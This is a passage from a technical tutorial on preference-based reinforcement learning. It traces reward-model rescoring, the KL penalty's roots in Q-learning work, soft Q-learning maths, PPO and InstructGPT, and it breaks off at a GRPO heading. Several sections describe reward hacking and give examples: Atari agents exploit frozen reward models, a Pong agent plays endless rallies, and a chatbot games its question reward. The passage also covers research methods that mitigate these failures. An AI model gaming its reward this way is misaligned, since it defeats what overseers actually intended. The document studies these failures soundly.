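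*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) provided better evidence that off-policy learning suits learned rewards. It combined soft actor-critic (SAC) with a reward model and rescored the whole replay buffer after every update to that model. Before asking for any labels, the agent explored with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips would show varied behaviour. On three simulated walking and running tasks, 1,400 synthetic labels were enough to match SAC trained on the true reward. A PPO version of Christiano and colleagues' method fell short of PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. Lee and colleagues tested rescoring separately on the four-legged robot, where it greatly improved performance.

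Rescoring is still used. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a DQN learns from a language model's preferences, and each new version of the reward model rescores all stored transitions. Q-learning can therefore handle a changing reward, so this problem does not by itself explain why RLHF came to rely on policy gradients.

### Exploiting a frozen reward model

To examine the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues took the best one from each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier than one that is still changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model scored too highly, a problem known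 as reward hacking.

One cause was timing. The learned rewards usually matched the true ones well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. For example, if the learned reward comes slightly before the points are scored, an agent may be able to collect that reward repeatedly without scoring.

When labelling continued during training, such exploits did not last. An agent that finds one uses it often, so it soon appears in the clips. The annotator marks those clips as worse, and the next version of the reward model lowers their reward. Rescoring then applies the correction to every copy of the exploit in the replay buffer. In some runs, the true score still fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Christiano and colleagues had also found that they needed fresh labels. When they collected all their labels at the start, their Pong agent sometimes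 learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

This protection depends on the annotator recognising the exploit. The program that supplied most of the labels had access to the true score, so it always detected the exploit. Human annotators of Pong and Breakout preferred clips in which the agent hit the ball, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. More such labels would only have reinforced the behaviour.

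An agent can also play well even though its reward model is flawed. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, repeated the frozen-reward test with SAC on a simulated running robot. The longer the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, the better it ran, but the worse new agents did when trained on its reward model. They suspect that with longer training the labelled clips showed mostly good running, so the reward model had little information about a beginner's clumsy movements. In a small grid world, averaging five reward models removed the failures, because the models' accidental high rewards in rarely visited places partly cancelled out.

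### Errors in the values and errors in the reward

Q-learning overestimates values because it takes the maximum of several noisy Q-values, which favours overrated actions. Reward hacking is similar, since choosing the answer that a noisy reward model scores highest favours overrated answers.

Further experience can correct the agent's errors but not the reward model's. If an agent overrates AB, it writes AB, receives a reward of 0 and lowers its estimate. If the reward model gives BA a score of 1.1, the agent receives 1.1 every time it writes BA, which reinforces the mistake. Double Q-learning doesn't help, because two Q-networks trained on the same reward model will both learn the value 1.1. Only information from outside the loop, such as a new human label, can reveal the error.

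The two errors can also combine, since bootstrapping carries an overestimated reward into the values of earlier states. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from preferences offline, lowers the discount factor where value estimates vary most, so that less of the error spreads.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to keep exploits out of the replay buffer. When a transition has a surprising reward, their method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the transition and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current reward model and Q-function, and rejects the transition if including it lowers the score. If those scores are within ε of the true returns, accepting a transition can reduce the true return by at most 2ε, where ε includes errors in both the reward model and the Q-function.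 On four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. But it needs initial data free of exploits, and its tests used faulty programmed rewards instead of human preferences.

For language models, fresh labels have helped less than they did in Atari. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, reward-model training and PPO, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Each round narrowed the gap between predicted and true reward, but some exploitation of the reward model remained after the fourth, despite a small KL penalty. The best results came from keeping all the earlier labels and restarting the language model from its original state each round. Models that continued from an over-optimised state often failed to recover.

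The Atari agent did recover without a restart. Frequent labelling may explain part of the difference, since the agent's reward model was updated 500 times during training, before most exploits could become entrenched. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make similarly frequent corrections without human labels. While a model trains, a second language model periodically reads its answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this let training continue longer before quality declined.

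## Q-learning on language models and the source of RLHF's KL penalty

In the Atari experiments, exploits of the reward model disappeared because new labels kept arriving. RLHF has another safeguard, the KL penalty, which needs no new labels and lowers a model's reward as it moves away from the model it started as. The penalty reached language models through Q-learning. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, used it to tune networks that generate melodies and molecules, and Jaques then applied it to chatbots with another group.

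### Tuning a model without overwriting it

Jaques and colleagues began with a small recurrent network that had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note in a melody. It worked like a language model with 38 possible tokens. Its melodies were dull, with about 63 per cent of the notes in excessively repetitive passages. The researchers wrote a reward based on textbook rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating a motif. These rules don't fully describe good music, so the network also had to keep what it had learned from real songs.

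One copy of the trained network became the Q-network and another became its target network, as in DQN. A third copy stayed fixed and supplied the probability that the original model would have given each note. In RLHF, the corresponding fixed copy is the reference policy, π_ref.

The simplest of their three methods adds β log π_ref(a|s) to the reward for each note and then runs ordinary Q-learning. With β = 0.5, a note with a reference probability of one half costs 0.35, and a note with a probability of 0.001 costs 3.5. The best policy under this reward still picks the same note whenever it meets the same state. That is a poor way to write music, so after training Jaques and colleagues sampled the notes instead, with higher probabilities for higher Q-values. The other two methods also subtract β log π(a|s), which favours variety, and so maximise

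E[ Σ ( r(s,a) − β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ) ]

This is the RLHF objective, with the penalty spread over the tokens. Jaques and colleagues divide the reward by a constant c instead of multiplying the penalty by β, which is equivalent when β = c.

### The soft Bellman equation

Ordinary Q-learning takes a maximum over next actions because the best policy always chooses the best action. With the KL penalty, the best policy balances reward against staying close to the reference policy, so its value needs a different formula. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) gives a short derivation.

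Take one state, and let Q(s,a) be the value of action a, including all later penalties but not the penalty for a itself. The policy should maximise the average of Q(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). Define

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β)

V(s) is the number that makes the probabilities in the second line add up to 1. Taking the logarithm of that line and rearranging gives

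Q(s,a) = β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + V(s)

Substituting this expression for Q(s,a) in the quantity to be maximised cancels the reference policy and leaves V(s) − β KL(π‖π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*, and V(s) is the value it achieves.

The soft Bellman equation follows at once:

Q(s,a) = E[ r + γV(s′) ]

It has the same form as the equation for Q*, but with the smooth maximum V(s′) in place of the hard maximum. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) proved in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* that the soft operation is also a contraction when γ is below 1, so a table still converges under the usual conditions on visits and step sizes.

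Because Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage, the inverse formula for Q gives each token's advantage as β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the optimal and reference policies. Direct preference optimisation, covered in a later section, relies on this identity.

### The two-token language with a soft maximum

Suppose the reference is the uniform policy and β = 0.5. The calculation runs backwards from the second token:

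V(A) = 0.5 log( ½e² + ½e⁰ ) = 0.717

V(B) = 0.5 log( ½e^1.6 + ½e^1.6 ) = 0.8

V(start) = 0.5 log( ½ exp(0.717/0.5) + ½ exp(0.8/0.5) ) = 0.760

The probability of opening with A is ½ exp((0.717 − 0.760)/0.5) = 0.459. A is the better opening under the hard maximum, with a Q* of 1 against 0.8 for B, but B is better under the soft maximum.

An opening B is worth more than an opening A because earning the higher reward after A requires departing from the reference. After an opening A, a policy that always collects the reward of 1 must write a second A twice as often as the reference does, which incurs a penalty of 0.5 × log 2 = 0.35 and leaves 0.65. The best compromise writes the second A 88 per cent of the time, for an expected reward of 0.88 and a penalty of 0.16, which leaves 0.72. After an opening B, both tokens earn 0.8, so the policy can follow the reference and incur no penalty. Todorov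 (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, describes this as a preference for error tolerance, meaning that a state is worth more if several ways of continuing from it are good.

AA is still the most likely answer, at 40 per cent, against 27 per cent each for BA and BB. B is the more likely first token because two good answers begin with it. By contrast, the best policy under the simplest reward in *Sequence Tutor* would always write AA here, because a uniform reference penalizes every token equally.

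The weight of the penalty decides which opening wins.

| β | V(A) | V(B) | V(start) | Probability of opening with A | Probability of AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.8 | 0.760 | 0.459 | 0.404 |
| 0.3 | 0.803 | 0.8 | 0.801 | 0.502 | 0.485 |
| 0.1 | 0.931 | 0.8 | 0.885 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Towards 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When β is very large, the model stays at the reference, and the values are those of the uniform policy. As β goes to zero, the smooth maximum becomes the hard maximum and the values approach Q*. The preferred opening switches when β is about 0.305.

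Soft actor-critic gives the same preferences at this temperature. Its values for the two states are higher by 0.5 × log 2 because it adds a bonus for entropy, while the KL form subtracts a penalty for departing from uniform choice.

### Why a smooth maximum overestimates less

In the earlier case where BA and BB are both worth 0.8 but the table has them at 0.7 and 0.9, the hard maximum is 0.1 too high, while the soft value with β = 0.5 is 0.81, only 0.01 too high. The hard maximum includes the full error of whichever estimate is largest. The soft value weights a small change in any estimate by the policy's probability of taking that action, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. With β = 0.1 the soft value rises to 0.843, and most of the benefit is gone when β is close to zero.

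For a large vocabulary, the reference probably matters more than the smoothness. Suppose π_ref gives a nonsensical word a probability of one in a million and another word a probability near one. At β = 0.5, the nonsensical word's estimated value must be about 6.9 higher than the other's before the two are equally probable under the policy. An ordinary maximum would select the nonsensical word if its estimate were higher by any amount.

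Some bias remains because noise also affects a smooth maximum. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) studies a related formula, which averages the Q-values with weights that grow exponentially with value, and proves that its overestimation never exceeds that of the hard maximum, but does not show that it vanishes. A strong penalty causes the opposite error, pulling the estimate below Q*, towards the value of the reference. Fox and colleagues point out that some weight in between must give no bias, though nobody knows it in advance. They use the reference as a temporary aid in reaching Q*, starting with a strong penalty and weakening it as data accumulate, so that their algorithm ends as ordinary Q-learning. Jaques and colleagues keep the penalty permanently because they also want to preserve what the reference has learned.

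### Melodies and molecules

The two soft methods in *Sequence Tutor* have the same optimum but differ in what the network outputs. In G-learning, named after Fox and colleagues' algorithm, the network outputs Q/β, and the program multiplies in the reference probabilities when it chooses a note. In Ψ-learning, the network outputs Q/β + log π_ref, which can be used directly as the scores that a language model converts to probabilities. The table gives figures for 100,000 melodies from each model.

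| Measure | Original model | Q-learning with log π_ref | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repetitions | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |

A fourth network, trained only on the rules, chose notes to which the original model gave a typical probability of 0.026, or about 1 in 38. By the original model's standards, it was playing at random. The three methods with a reference all stayed closer to the songs.

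Listeners recruited online compared pairs of melodies, giving 192 ratings in all. They preferred the output of all three tuned models to the original's, and preferred Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning. The listeners did not hear the network trained on rules alone, so the ratings don't show how much of the improvement came from the reference. Plain Q-learning with log π_ref did as well as Ψ-learning, so the ratings are not evidence for the soft maximum either.

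G-learning has the same objective as Ψ-learning, so its poor results must have another cause. Jaques and colleagues attribute them to the way G-learning mixes in the original model's probabilities, which strongly favour repeated notes. The starting weights may have made this worse. A G-network that starts as a copy of the original model counts the original's probabilities twice, once in its own output and once when they are multiplied in, whereas a Ψ-network that starts the same way is already correct for a reward of zero.

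For molecules, the network generated chemical formulas as strings of characters, and the reward measured whether a string was a valid molecule and how suitable it looked as a drug. Ψ-learning raised the share of valid strings from 30.3 to 35.8 per cent and made the molecules easier to synthesise. But a general score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, although it was part of the reward, because the model had shifted towards simple, carbon-rich molecules. In earlier attempts it had repeated the letter N or produced long chains of carbon atoms, until the researchers added penalties for both. Carbon is common in real molecules, so the reference model gave it a high probability and the KL penalty did little to discourage it. The penalty is generally weak against exploits to which the reference model already assigns a high probability.

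### Learning from recorded conversations

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues studied English conversation. They put more than 40 chatbots online, recorded 14,232 pairs of user message and reply, and trained new models on those pairs alone. The learning was offline and the vocabulary had 20,000 words, so each hard maximum was taken over 20,000 noisy estimates, most of which had no supporting data.

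Most of the reward came from how people reacted. A network that predicts emojis scored the mood of the user's reply, and the program also measured the length of the conversation and counted the words people typed and each "ha". The reward was also higher when the chatbot stayed close in meaning to the user's message and when it asked questions. The researchers could compute all these rewards after the conversations were over, so they could try several on the same data.

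They compared their KL-control models with three baselines, all of which started from a pretrained model:

- Batch Q is ordinary deep Q-learning on the file, with a target network.
- Batch Q + MC runs the target network five times with different parts switched off at random, and uses the lowest of the five values.
- DBCQ (discrete batch-constrained Q-learning) draws candidate words from the pretrained model and picks the one with the highest Q-value.

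Ninety online workers chatted with the finished models and gave 718 ratings on seven-point scales. The total in the table is the sum of the scores for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so the maximum is 35.

| Method | Quality | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBCQ | 1.64 | 1.87 | 10.58 |
| Batch Q | 1.87 | 2.36 | 11.91 |
| Batch Q + MC | 1.85 | 2.46 | 11.07 |
| KL-control with Q-learning | 2.38 | 3.24 | 13.98 |
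| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 2.33 | 3.73 | 14.67 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning and an averaged reference | 2.60 | 3.47 | 14.44 |

Plain batch Q-learning failed. The chatbot it trained asked a question in every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". The reward for asking questions was the only part that didn't depend on the user. Nothing in the training kept the chatbot's output close to real English, and it kept moving further from the pretrained model.

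DBCQ did worst of all, although it chose only words from the pretrained model's shortlist. Its Q-network had drifted just as Batch Q's had, so its values for ordinary language meant little, and ranking the shortlist by those values led it to pick odd words.

As a group, the KL-control models beat the baselines by a statistically significant margin. The differences among the KL-control models are smaller than the margins of error, about 1.8 points on the total score. As with the melodies, the evidence supports using the reference policy but doesn't settle whether the soft maximum helps.

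The scores were low in absolute terms. Tuning drew more positive reactions from users, but Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that it did not raise the quality ratings above those of the pretrained model. They take this as a sign that the rewards covered only part of what makes a conversation good. When they trained on one reward at a time, the reward based on the mood of users' replies gave the highest total score, 15.40, while training on users' explicit up and down votes gave only 13.00. Users seldom voted, so the votes provided little training data. RLHF later avoided this shortage by paying people to compare answers.

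The melody and dialogue experiments used a discount factor of 0.5, far below the 1 now usual for text. At 0.5, a reward ten tokens away counts for about a thousandth of its size, and if every step adds the same error to its target, the accumulated error is at most twice that of a single step. This made bootstrapping much safer, but neither experiment tested whether soft Q-learning can assign credit across a long answer.

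### From Q-learning to PPO

Later in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI tuned a much larger language model on human comparisons. They write that they use a KL constraint "Following Jaques et al.", and they cite both studies. Their objective is the same as in the KL-control models, except that a learned reward model replaces composition rules or users' moods. RLHF's KL penalty therefore came from Q-learning research, although Ziegler and colleagues maximised their objective with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and learned no Q-values.

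The penalty's purpose also changed. In the dialogue study, it compensated for missing data, because the models could not try out new replies. Ziegler and colleagues' model wrote new answers throughout training, so it did not need the penalty for that. They give three other purposes. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the model's answers in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it is also part of the task definition, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty is still used in current practice, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, implementations usually apply it at each token and add the reward model's score at the end.

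Switching from policy gradients to Q-learning does not change the optimum, and it barely changes the updates if the data come from the current policy. Schulman and colleagues take a network that represents Q as β log(π/π_ref) + V and train it by soft Q-learning. They show that the gradient of the squared error is the sum of β times the policy gradient for the penalised reward and a term that trains V to predict that reward, which is an ordinary actor-critic update. On Atari games, their soft Q-learning program closely matched the learning curves of A3C, a policy-gradient method. With old data or data from another source, as in the dialogue study, the two kinds of method make different updates.

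### Control theory and Bayesian inference

The penalised objective predates its use on sequences. About a decade before *Sequence Tutor*, Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* described a system that moves randomly between states unless controlled. A controller may change the transition probabilities in any way, but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. Control theorists call this KL control. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, trace the approach from Todorov and the physicist Hilbert Kappen through Jaques to Ziegler. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes straight from control theory to Ziegler and omits the Q-learning work.

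Todorov's main discovery was that the Bellman equation becomes linear when written in terms of exp(V/β) instead of V. For text without a discount, exp(V(start)/β) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's own answers. In the example, the average of 7.39, 1, 4.95 and 4.95 is 4.57, and 0.5 × log 4.57 gives 0.760 again. This calculation uses no maximum and no bootstrapping, but rare answers with high rewards dominate the average. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy this way for small divergences, but large ones would have required too many samples.

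Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, showed that the whole cost of a trajectory can be written as a single KL divergence, which turns the search for the best control into a problem of probabilistic inference. For a complete answer y, the optimum is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The answer AA gets 0.25 × 7.39 / 4.57 = 0.404, exactly what the token-by-token calculation gave. With γ = 1, the token-level and completion-level views agree.

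Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tuned model approximates the posterior. One could sample from the posterior without any training by drawing answers from the uniform policy and keeping every AA, 67 per cent of the BAs and BBs, and 14 per cent of the ABs. The kept answers would have exactly the probabilities of the soft solution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the equivalence for agent trajectories.

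On this reading, the penalty does more than guard against a faulty reward. Without it, the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect. A language model would then explain a poem in the same words every time, which is undesirable. Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty makes models degenerate, while methods that match a target distribution work well without maximising a reward. Such methods can also pursue aims that a score for a single answer cannot express. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues give the example of requiring that half of all generated texts mention women.

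The argument holds for the objective, but values are still needed. A model that writes one token at a time needs the total posterior probability of the completions each token leads to, and exp(V/β) is that quantity. Kappen and colleagues credit Todorov with showing that the Bellman equation computes the backward messages of an inference algorithm, so inference and value learning are the same calculation here. The Bayesian reading also has gaps that its proponents admit. It offers little help in choosing β, and it does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. It also does not correct a bad reward. If a faulty reward model scores BA at 1.1, the posterior at β = 0.5 gives BA 40 per cent and AA 33 per cent. The wrong answer is still the most likely, although hard Q-learning would write it every time.

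Researchers now disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four works from 2025 that got better results without it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) agrees that a fixed reference can hold a model back when training has to take it far from its starting point, but warns that removing every constraint often leads to incoherent text. The choice may depend on the source of the reward. One purpose Ziegler and colleagues list for the penalty is to keep answers where the reward model is reliable, which matters less when the reward comes from checking the answer itself.

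## RLHF with PPO, and training without a critic

Ziegler and colleagues trained their model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. Rather than starting from a Bellman equation, policy-gradient methods estimate how the average reward would change if each weight in the model changed slightly.

### Deriving the policy gradient

Take a single prompt and leave the KL penalty aside. A model with weights θ has the expected reward

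J(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Changing θ changes the probabilities π(y) but not the rewards, so the gradient (the list of slopes of J with respect to each weight) is Σ r(y) ∇π(y). No program could add up that sum for real text. But the slope of a logarithm gives ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and therefore

∇J(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

This is an average over the model's own answers, so we can estimate it from a sample. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each sampled answer pushes up the probability of all its tokens in proportion to its reward. In a game, the sum would also include the log-probabilities of the environment's responses, but these don't depend on θ, so their gradient is zero. The method therefore needs no model of the environment, like Q-learning.

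Lambert traces this update to REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, the same year as Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof. The name is an acronym for the parts of the update: a learning rate, the reward minus an offset, and the term ∇log π. REINFORCE adjusts the policy after the reward arrives, without storing values or bootstrapping.

The offset, now usually called a baseline, can be any number b that does not depend on the chosen action. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so Σ π(a) b ∇log π(a) = b ∇Σ π(a) = 0. But it can greatly reduce the noise. In the two-token language, the model gives an opening A a score, which it then converts to a probability. Under the uniform policy, increasing that score raises the log-probability of an opening A at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of an opening B at the same rate. The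 table shows the slope with respect to this score estimated from each sampled answer, using three different weights.

| Answer | Weight: the reward | Weight: the reward minus 0.65 | Weight: the opening token's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | +0.5 | +0.175 | −0.075 |
| AB | 0 | −0.325 | −0.075 |
| BA | −0.4 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| BB | −0.4 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Average | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
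| Variance | 0.137 | 0.031 | 0 |

A baseline equal to the average reward cuts the variance by more than three quarters. Using the true advantage removes the variance completely in this example, because the advantage doesn't depend on which second token the model wrote. This reduction in variance is the argument for learning values within a policy-gradient method.

All three columns lower the probability of an opening A, which is right for the uniform policy even though A has the higher Q*. If the model has a separate score for each token and takes very small steps along the exact gradient, the probability of opening with A first falls from 50 to about 39 per cent. Meanwhile, a second A becomes more likely after the first. Once the probability of that second A passes 80 per cent, A is the better opening, so the gradient starts to raise the probability of opening with A and the model eventually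 learns to write AA.

Recovery is harder if the model starts out following A with A less often. If it did so only 10 per cent of the time at first, the probability of opening with A would fall to about 1 in 1,600 before rising again. A model learning from a few thousand sampled answers might settle on B permanently. Q-learning with a table would avoid this as long as its stored data included AA.

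### PPO's clipped objective

Strictly, a batch of answers is good for only one update, because the average in the policy gradient is over the current policy's answers, and the update changes the policy. Generating text is slow, so developers want to take several steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn that doing this with the plain policy gradient often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. Their objective uses the ratio ρ = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s), where π_old is the policy that generated the batch, and maximises

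E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ]

Here A is the estimated advantage, and the clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε typically 0.2. Suppose the model wrote the answer AA when its second token had a probability of 0.5, and that token's advantage is +0.5. Raising the token's probability improves the objective only up to 0.6. For the answer AB, suppose the second token also had a probability of 0.5 but its advantage is −0.5. Lowering its probability improves the objective only down to 0.4. Taking the minimum matters when a probability has moved the wrong way. If other updates have raised the probability of the second token in AB to 0.7, the unclipped term is −0.7 and the clipped term is −0.6. The objective uses the lower value, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

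Clipping at 0.2 gave an average score of 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best result. Replacing clipping with a KL penalty for moving away from the old policy gave at most 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because one task ended far below random behaviour. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average score over all of training in 30. ACER, an actor-critic method that also learns from replayed experience, had the best final score in 28, and PPO in 19. PPO's advantage was therefore more that it learned quickly and simply than that it reached the highest final scores.

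"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" also says that Q-learning with function approximation is poorly understood and fails on many simple problems. As evidence, it points out that nobody had shown DQN to work well on continuous control. TD3 and soft actor-critic, which borrow much from Q-learning and work well on continuous control, appeared the following year.

In RLHF, clipping restrains movement away from the policy that generated the current batch, so its reference point changes with every batch. The KL penalty always compares the model with the same fixed reference, π_ref, so it can limit the total drift even when the model changes slowly.

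### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

PPO gets an advantage for every token from its critic, which learns V(s) by reducing its squared error. PPO usually combines the critic's estimates by a formula from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

Â = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

δ₁ is the TD error at the current step, δ₂ is the error at the next, and so on. The parameter λ has the same role as in PQN's λ-returns. At λ = 0, only the current TD error counts and the estimate relies fully on bootstrapping. At λ = 1 and with no discount, the values in between cancel. For an opening A in the answer AA, the two TD errors are V(A) − V(start) and 1 − V(A), and their sum is 1 − V(start), which is the actual reward minus a baseline.

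The table gives estimates of the advantage of an opening A under the uniform policy. The true advantage is −0.15. In the last column, the critic values the text "A" at 0.9 instead of 0.5 but is otherwise correct.

| λ | When the answer is AA | When the answer is AB | Average | Average if V(A) is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
| 0.95 | +0.325 | −0.625 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
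| 1 | +0.35 | −0.65 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

A low λ removes noise when the critic is accurate. Because this critic is inaccurate, λ = 0 pushes the policy in the wrong direction, while λ = 0.95 lets through only a twentieth of the error. Schulman and colleagues consider bias a more serious problem than noise, because a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited data. Setting λ to 1 in a policy-gradient method removes bootstrapping altogether, so a bad critic only makes learning noisier. Q-learning has no setting that removes bootstrapping altogether and still leads to Q*.

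The choice of λ has a larger effect on long answers. At λ = 0.95, a TD error 100 tokens later is scaled down to 0.6 per cent of its size, and one 1,000 tokens later to practically nothing. The training signal for the early tokens of a long answer therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's estimates rather than the final reward.

### PPO on human preferences

Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. People chose the best of four continuations, and the reward model learned from these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula extended to four options. PPO then trained the language model without discounting rewards, making four passes over each batch.

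Changing the style of a text took few labels. Judges preferred the model tuned on 5,000 labels to the original 88 per cent of the time when the goal was happy text and 86 per cent when it was vivid description. Using 20,000 labels made no clear difference. In a test with a known reward, the policy PPO had found after 2 million continuations scored well below the estimated optimum for the same KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

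After training on 60,000 human labels, the model wrote summaries of Reddit posts that judges preferred to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. For news articles, the figure was 84 per cent. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit and 98 per cent for news, and judges slightly preferred a summary made of the source's first three sentences. Copying made the summaries more accurate: 29 of 30 news summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model. The problem lay in what the labels measured rather than in PPO. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers working quickly checked for copying as a sign of accuracy.

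A bug showed what the reward and the KL penalty each contribute. It reversed the sign of the reward, but the KL penalty still kept the model close to natural language. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce fluent, sexually explicit text.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, which applied the method to a much wider range of requests. The team hired about 40 contractors and trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised learning on demonstrations, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. Most of the prompts came from customers.

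"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes an environment that presents a prompt, receives a whole response, returns one reward and ends the episode. PPO still works at the token level, because the KL penalty applies to every token and the critic estimates a value at every position. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, so its initial estimates are reasonable at the end of a response but less reliable for unfinished text. All the reward models had 6 billion parameters, even for the largest policy. This saved computation, and training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a critic.

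Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. These comparisons include the benefit of supervised learning on demonstrations. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model alone 73 per cent of the time, and this comparison isolates the effect of the later stages. On tasks where an answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

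PPO also made the models worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, and this hardly changed the labellers' preferences.

Human agreement limited all these results. Labellers who had supplied training data agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. The reward models predicted these labellers' choices with 72 per cent accuracy and other labellers' choices with 70 per cent.

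Neither project compared PPO with a value-based method. Ziegler and colleagues adopted PPO without testing alternatives, and Ouyang and colleagues followed the procedure of earlier work on summaries. The results show that PPO was good enough to make RLHF useful, but not that Q-learning would have failed.

### What PPO and Q-learning have in common

PPO's critic draws on the same theory as Q-learning. It estimates expected future reward, uses TD errors, and bootstraps when λ is below 1. These ideas are older than Q-learning. Barto, Sutton and Anderson's 1983 pole-balancing program already had an actor and a critic that learned by temporal differences. PPO and Q-learning are better described as separate descendants of that work, and PPO's rule for changing the policy comes from REINFORCE.

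Unlike Q-learning, PPO does not take a maximum over actions. Under the uniform policy, its critic learns values of 0.65 for the start, 0.5 for the text "A" and 0.8 for the text "B". These are values for the current policy, not optimal values, and V(A) approaches 1 only as the model learns to follow A with A. Without the maximum, PPO has no built-in tendency to select overestimated actions, although it can still exploit a reward model that scores some responses too highly.

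PPO also has to keep generating new answers, because it discards each batch after a few passes. This keeps training close to on-policy and so avoids the full "deadly triad" that can make Q-learning diverge, but PPO cannot learn the value of an answer that the current policy never writes. It lacks tabular Q-learning's guarantee of reaching Q*. At best, its updates follow the true gradient of the expected reward at the current policy.

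### GRPO: a group of answers in place of a critic

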